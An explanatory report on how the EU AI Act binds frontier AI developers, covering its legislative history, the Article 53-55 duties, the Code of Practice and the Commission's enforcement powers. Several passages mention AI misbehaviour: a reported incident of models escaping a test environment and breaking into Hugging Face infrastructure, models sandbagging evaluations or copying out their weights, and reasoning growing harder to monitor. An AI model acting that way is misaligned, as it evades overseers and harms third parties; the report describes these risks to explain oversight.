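# Binding EU oversight of frontier AI developers: the AI Act and the options beyond it

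## What is the AI Act, and how did it come to cover frontier developers?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to AI that companies supply in any of the 27 member states, wherever they are based. Most of the text covers particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. One chapter covers the developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind ChatGPT and similar products, and places the heaviest duties on those who develop the most capable ones. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not include this chapter. Lawmakers added it during the negotiations that followed. A few weeks before those negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace it with self-regulation.

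### How the EU makes and enforces a regulation

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which works much like a national statute but applies across the whole Union. *Article 113* makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so companies must obey it without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, sets goals that each member state writes into national law.

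The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit. Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the original proposal, and both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. Each first settles its own position, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. The chair of the Council, known as the presidency, passes to a different member state every six months. The state holding it drafts the compromises among governments, which is why Slovenia, France and Spain each have a part in the history of the model rules.

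Member states usually handle enforcement, and the AI Act requires them to name national authorities to police most AI products. The exception is general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself.

The Act rests chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). This legal basis affects the Act's shape, because a single-market law naturally attaches its duties to when a product reaches the market. Much of the later argument about frontier AI concerns what happens before then.

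### The design of 2021

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, took its method from EU product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer checks that a toy or a lift meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Madiega, 2024), describes how the proposal applied this method to AI by sorting systems according to what people use them for.

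A few uses would be banned, including social scoring by public authorities and harmful subliminal manipulation. A longer list would count as high-risk, including exam scoring, checks on travel documents, police assessment of evidence, and AI in medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on testing, data, human oversight and cybersecurity before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes would face only transparency requirements, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. All other uses, such as spam filters and video games, would face no new obligations.

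The sorting depends on what the Act calls "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions and sales material. A tool for ranking job applicants has an obvious intended purpose, but a language model that can rank applicants, debug code and write a wedding speech does not. The proposal contained no specific provisions on such models. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023) reports that scientists warned this left a loophole, since the law would cover individual applications but not the model underneath them.

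The loophole created two problems. First, if a small firm built a hiring tool on another company's model, the small firm would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the company that trained the model, and could best test or retrain it, might have to meet none. Second, some dangers are not tied to a particular product. Nobody markets a model as an aid to cyberattacks, so a list of intended uses would not cover a model that happens to be good at them.

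### How the models came in

The Future of Life Institute and others raised the gap as early as August 2021, in the public consultation, according to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the institute, a non-profit that campaigned for rules on these models.

The Council's first approach was to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency circulated a text with a new Article 52a, which excluded general-purpose systems unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Uuk describes this as the first hint that such systems needed their own treatment, which is a generous reading because the text proposed to exempt them. In May 2022, the French presidency proposed deleting Article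 52a and giving some of the duties to providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows.

Member states agreed on their common position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that some of the high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and adopt an implementing act (a measure that sets uniform detail for applying a law) to specify how those requirements would apply.

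OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament steering the bill, told Table.Media in *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in the autumn the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. He guessed that quite a few governments had since changed their minds.

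Parliament went further than the Council in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (IAPP, *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*). The position included a new Article 28b with duties specifically for "foundation models", then the term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. These models would not count as high-risk merely for being foundation models, but those that generate content would have additional duties (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*).

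Trilogues ran from June to December. By the autumn the Spanish presidency was working towards a tiered scheme, with stricter rules for more powerful models, but France, Germany and Italy then opposed it. Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, attributed their opposition to pressure from AI companies in those countries, the best known of which were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports their argument that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which was also the reasoning behind the 2021 proposal. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets covering intended uses and the results of bias studies, with penalties only after repeated breaches.

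The three governments had a reasonable point about adaptability. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) notes that they saw European technical standards as a way to keep up with future developments, which a statute does badly. But their plan left the original gap open, because no one has to examine the model itself if only applications carry legal duties. A developer that ignored the code would also have faced no penalty at first. Parliament wanted the obligations in the law, and one parliament official told Euractiv that the governments' paper was "a declaration of war".

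The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the rules. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after a final session of about 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May.

The result gave both camps part of what they wanted. The Act itself sets binding duties, backed by fines. But the most demanding duties apply only to the top tier of models, and much of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. It is hard to tell how much the November paper contributed to this outcome, because the idea of tiers was already under discussion.

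Uuk draws on this history to argue that lawmakers adapted to the technology rather than simply falling behind it. The record partly supports this. Critics had named the problem fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, but in that time the Council only moved from an exemption to a postponement. A majority for detailed duties on the models themselves formed only once millions of people were using one.

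### Two tracks, and the terms that sort developers

The finished Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and general-purpose models according to their capability (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*). Chapters II to IV contain the rules for systems, and Chapter V contains the rules for models. Here, a model is the trained network, and a system is the finished product that people use, with a model inside it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models. A company that makes both has duties under both sets of rules.

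The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the Act's definitions of the terms that determine who falls under Chapter V. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

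A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A company can be a provider even if it gives its model away for free.

Systemic risk separates the top tier from the rest. It means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency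 requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the technology advances, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may fall well short of it today. In practice, the first test is a fixed threshold of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model), above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

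"Frontier developers" is a convenient name, not used in the Act, for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, who have the heaviest duties under Chapter V. The updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendment changed none of these definitions.

### When the rules apply, and who applies them

The Act took effect in stages. Uuk sets out the dates for general-purpose models, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives those for high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk dates in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first regulation to amend the Act.

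| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, with fines among its powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
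| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside other products apply |

The chapter lawmakers added late is now enforceable, but because of the postponement, the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal are in most cases still more than a year from applying. Model providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. In June 2023, Parliament had called for a new EU body of that name, but in the Act, "AI Office" legally means the Commission. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates national enforcement and advises the Commission. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts support the AI Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk. Companies, civil society groups and academics can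 offer their expertise to the Board and the Commission through the Advisory Forum. Only the Commission can order a frontier developer to comply with Chapter V or fine it for failing to.

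## What must a frontier developer do under the Act?

Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set out a frontier developer's duties. Some apply to every provider of a general-purpose model and mostly concern documentation. A frontier developer has four more, which concern the dangers of the model itself. The articles are short and leave much unspecified, such as how much testing is enough and how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice provides most of the practical detail.

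### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* first requires a provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider has to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority only if they request it.

Providers must also give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information about its capabilities and limitations to meet their own duties under the Act, although providers can protect their trade secrets. This closes part of the gap that the 2021 proposal left for small firms. A downstream company that thinks a model provider is breaking the rules can now tell the AI Office through a dedicated channel, which the European Commission announced in August 2026.

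Every provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive lets rightholders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the policy must include a way to detect and respect those opt-outs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, points out that this duty applies to any model the provider places on the EU market, even one trained in a country with looser copyright rules. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template, which came out on 24 July 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

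Article 54 applies to providers from outside the EU, which include most of the best-known frontier developers. Before placing a model on the EU market, they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and respond to the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why.

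Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its architecture, usage information and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Commission's guidelines also rule out monetisation, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A qualifying provider does not have to prepare the documentation for authorities, prepare the information for downstream companies or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public training summary.

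None of these exemptions covers a model with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a frontier model has the same duties under the Act as one that sells access to it. This makes sense because once people have downloaded a model, they can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

### Four more duties for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the text of the duties that apply only to the top tier. A frontier developer must:

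- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

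The article sets no numerical requirements, such as a pass mark for an evaluation, a deadline in days or a maximum level of risk. The word "development" in the second duty suggests that some of the work must start before release, but people disagree about how far the duties cover models that a company never releases.

### Where the Code of Practice stands in law

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

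Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act. Articles 53 and 55 let them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) is available. A harmonised standard would give them more protection, because those that followed it would have a legal presumption of conformity. The Code carries no such presumption, and the version hosted by the Future of Life Institute states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

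A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies have to report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. They should also expect "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access", according to the guidelines as quoted by Skadden (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well.

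Some lawyers doubt that signing the code is really voluntary. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, of the law firm William Fry, who noted that signatories could fall short and still count as acting in good faith. The US administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. There is clearly some pressure to sign, but part of the difference in treatment would exist under any scheme of this kind, because a regulator has fewer questions to ask when it already knows what a company has agreed to do.

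About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Euronews reported in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, still including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the most demanding part of the Code, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

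The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the signatories as "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models. That seems fair, but the companies that have not signed matter because they include Meta and several Chinese developers, which have published the weights of capable models. If one of those models presents systemic risk, the AI Office has to judge the company's own safety measures without a common template.

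### One new model, from framework to release

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose a company has signed the Code and is training its first frontier model.

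The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its frontier models. The Framework describes how the company will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as models become more capable. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a frontier model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

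The Framework must also show who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Typically, a board committee would oversee risk, and the heads of research and product would own it. A chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products would monitor it, and internal auditors would check that the arrangements work. The Code lets companies divide the roles differently, but a company that follows this pattern, to the extent appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has met the requirement.

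During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. It must then complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market.

**Choosing the risks.** Four risks are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
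- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code suggests many candidates, including major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The company decides which of these are systemic for its model, so two companies with similar models could have different lists. It then writes scenarios for how each risk on its list might lead to harm.

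**Setting the tiers.** For each compulsory risk, the company defines a series of risk tiers. A cyber tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is sound. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. The Code does not prescribe where to set any tier or how large the margin should be.

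The Code is much more specific about how to run the evaluations. Testers should have at least 20 business days for most risks and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They must push the model at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and guard against it underperforming on purpose. The company then uses the results and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may give these estimates as numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

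**Independent evaluators** must also test the model, and they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe under the Code. It can also go ahead without independent evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception may be hard to avoid while few organisations can do this work, though it is easy to criticise.

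**Adding safeguards.** The company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give early access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, at minimum by insiders and by a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The security requirements do not apply if a freely downloadable model is more capable than the company's own, because a thief would gain little.

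The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again.

**Reporting to the AI Office.** The company must explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The report also includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The company must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

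The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends a shorter one without delay. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model, so officials may not see the case for release until release day or later.

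### After release

The company must keep monitoring how people use the model, for example through user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) and searches of public forums. It must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an earlier safe one. This includes access to the released model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The company cannot retaliate against researchers who follow its rules for responsible disclosure. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

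If new evidence undermines the case for release, the company must update the Model Report within a reasonable time. Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines that case, such as adding powerful tools, it must finish a new assessment. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. The company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

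Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
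| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines come from the Code, not the Act. For Meta and any other frontier developer that has not signed the Code, the legal test is still "without undue delay".

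In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Code does not require a separate incident report for a near miss, such as when a model escapes from a test and someone stops it before it does any damage, although the company may have to update its Model Report.

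### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The most common criticism of this system is that developers write their own standards. The company in the example chose its tiers, decided how to use them and concluded that its model had passed. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They proposed that the EU build the capacity to verify what companies claim. Better verification would show only whether a model had stayed below a tier, and the company could still have set that tier in the wrong place.

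OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters where a developer draws the line. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses two decisions described in the document OpenAI published about the model. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. The same document disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), and committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability. Another company might have set that limit one model earlier. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such choices, because they depend partly on what people mean by "safe".

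Defenders of the Code can correctly reply that the AI Office is not legally required to accept a company's answer. Article 55 binds signatories too, and the Code requires them to justify their tiers as well as state them. If the Office finds a justification inadequate, the Commission can demand further safeguards, impose fines or have the model taken off the market. The Commission has begun to ask about such decisions. In November 2026 it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

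The AI Office has no fixed level of risk to hold companies to. It can compare the Frameworks of a dozen or so companies and challenge any that is unusually lax, but it would have a harder time if they were all lax in the same way. The Code defines "best practice" as what frontier developers accept as best. It often requires the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice, but that is a standard for methods and does not set a tolerable level of risk. The Office would have to argue each case on its merits, quite possibly after the model was already on sale.

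A second defence is that fixed levels would soon be out of date, and there is good evidence for this. When the Code came out, the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter warned that the Act's fixed compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models instead of a handful. They also wanted their own chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years. Martino Lena also accepts that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for such a fast-moving technology.

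However, this defence works better for tests than for harms. A cyber benchmark that is difficult today may be trivial next year, but the acceptable yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack need not change as models improve. Lawmakers could in principle set that figure and leave companies to show that they stay below it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in regulation. But these risks are difficult to measure, and if a company can describe a risk only as "moderate", nobody can tell whether it exceeds a numerical limit.

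Martino Lena proposes a more modest step for the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make value judgements, and each company would state what it chose at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies were outliers, and outsiders would have something specific to contest. Companies would still set their own limits, but the Office's list would determine which choices they had to disclose.

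## What can the Commission do when a developer falls short?

The Commission can demand documents from a frontier developer, test its model, order changes, take the model off the EU market and impose fines. Article 88 of the Act gives these powers over general-purpose models to the Commission alone. National authorities can ask the Commission to use them only when they need help with their own work under the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds rules of procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

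Each step has its own legal condition in the consolidated text of July 2026:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | None |
| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | The Panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the top tier |
| Request for information (Article 91) | None for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require; anything else must be necessary to assess compliance |
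| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information it has is insufficient or it is investigating systemic risk |
| Measures, up to withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a demand for mitigation also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

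The Commission does not have to take every step. It can move towards a fine without evaluating the model if a company's own documents show a breach.

### How a case starts

The AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories follow the Code. When it has doubts, it normally talks to the company first. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

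A case can also start with a downstream company's complaint about a breach of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself and give reasons. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. People who work with providers can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

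Members of the public have no such channel for models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute suggests that someone could instead complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed this reading of the Act.

The Scientific Panel can raise concerns more formally by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must set out the facts and the Panel's reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the Panel, at least 31 of its 60 experts, must agree to it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Office can ask for more information before the two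 weeks begin, and it can close the alert without taking any action.

The Panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request them, but the AI Office may refuse. An alert therefore puts pressure on the Office to act, and the amount of pressure probably depends on whether outsiders learn of the alert.

### Requesting information and testing the model

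The Commission does not need to suspect wrongdoing to formally request information from a company. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must provide and by when, and the possible fines. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

Evaluating a model is harder to justify. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it on two grounds, and in both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board but does not need its consent. The AI Office can evaluate any model to check whether the provider has complied with the Act, but only if the information already gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a top-tier model to investigate systemic risk, without an earlier request for information, so it can test a frontier model more readily than an ordinary one.

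The Act mentions access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) and access to source code. The procedural regulation goes much further, allowing the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

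The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, including members of the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

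### Ordering changes or taking a model off the market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined.

Oddly, withdrawal is the most drastic measure the Commission can demand but has one of the loosest conditions. The Commission need only find it "necessary and appropriate", whereas it can demand mitigation only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The difference may be smaller in practice, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A court would want to know why a lesser measure was not enough, and the Commission would struggle to explain that without having tested the model.

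The power to order compliance also has a gap, because it covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the four duties specific to frontier developers. Read literally, the Act does not let the Commission order a company to redo a poor risk assessment. The Commission can instead fine the company for the breach, restrict the model, or carry out its own evaluation and then demand mitigation. It can also raise the problem in a dialogue, where the company may offer to fix it.

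If a frontier developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make its commitments binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to competition law, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. He thinks such commitments could produce real changes without years of litigation, provided they are specific. Article 101 does not expressly list breaking a commitment as a ground for a fine, but the procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen the case.

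The procedural regulation also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

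This route could face a legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fines. A company could argue that a power to block a model concerns neither evaluations nor fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model where necessary, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

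### What the Commission cannot do

A frontier developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, but Articles 91 to 93 do not require developers to wait for an evaluation before release.

The Commission also has no standing right to be on a developer's premises. The rules for models do not provide for even an occasional inspection, but the rules for AI systems do. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Officials overseeing these systems can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. If the company obstructs them,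 they can call on national authorities and, where appropriate, the police.

Officials could search a company's European office in a case about its chatbot, but would have to send a written request in a case about the model inside it. This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the most serious risks come from the model. But extending the inspection power to models would have a limited effect, because the power applies only within the EU and many frontier developers do most of their research elsewhere.

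Daily penalties are also better defined for AI systems than for models. If a company refuses to give investigators access to an AI system, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" for model providers but sets no rate or trigger, so the clear sanction for refusing access to a model is a single fine.

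### How large the fine can be

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. That figure holds only if the percentage applies to the whole corporate group, which is also how the law firm Freshfields reads the Act's penalties in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*.

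The actual fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the company made under the Code. The Commission must also show intent or negligence. That may be difficult when a company has documented a careful judgement about risk that later proves wrong, because the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

Refusing to cooperate is easier to prove. A company can be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that each of these is "finable on its own". Article 101 applies the same ceiling to all breaches, although Christoph gives a lower one for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The single ceiling is sensible because,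 with a lower one for refusals, a company with something serious to hide could save money by staying silent.

### How long a contested case could take

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The procedural regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except the Commission's internal documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model providers also have the procedural rights that EU law gives companies in ordinary product safety cases.

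The company can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it.

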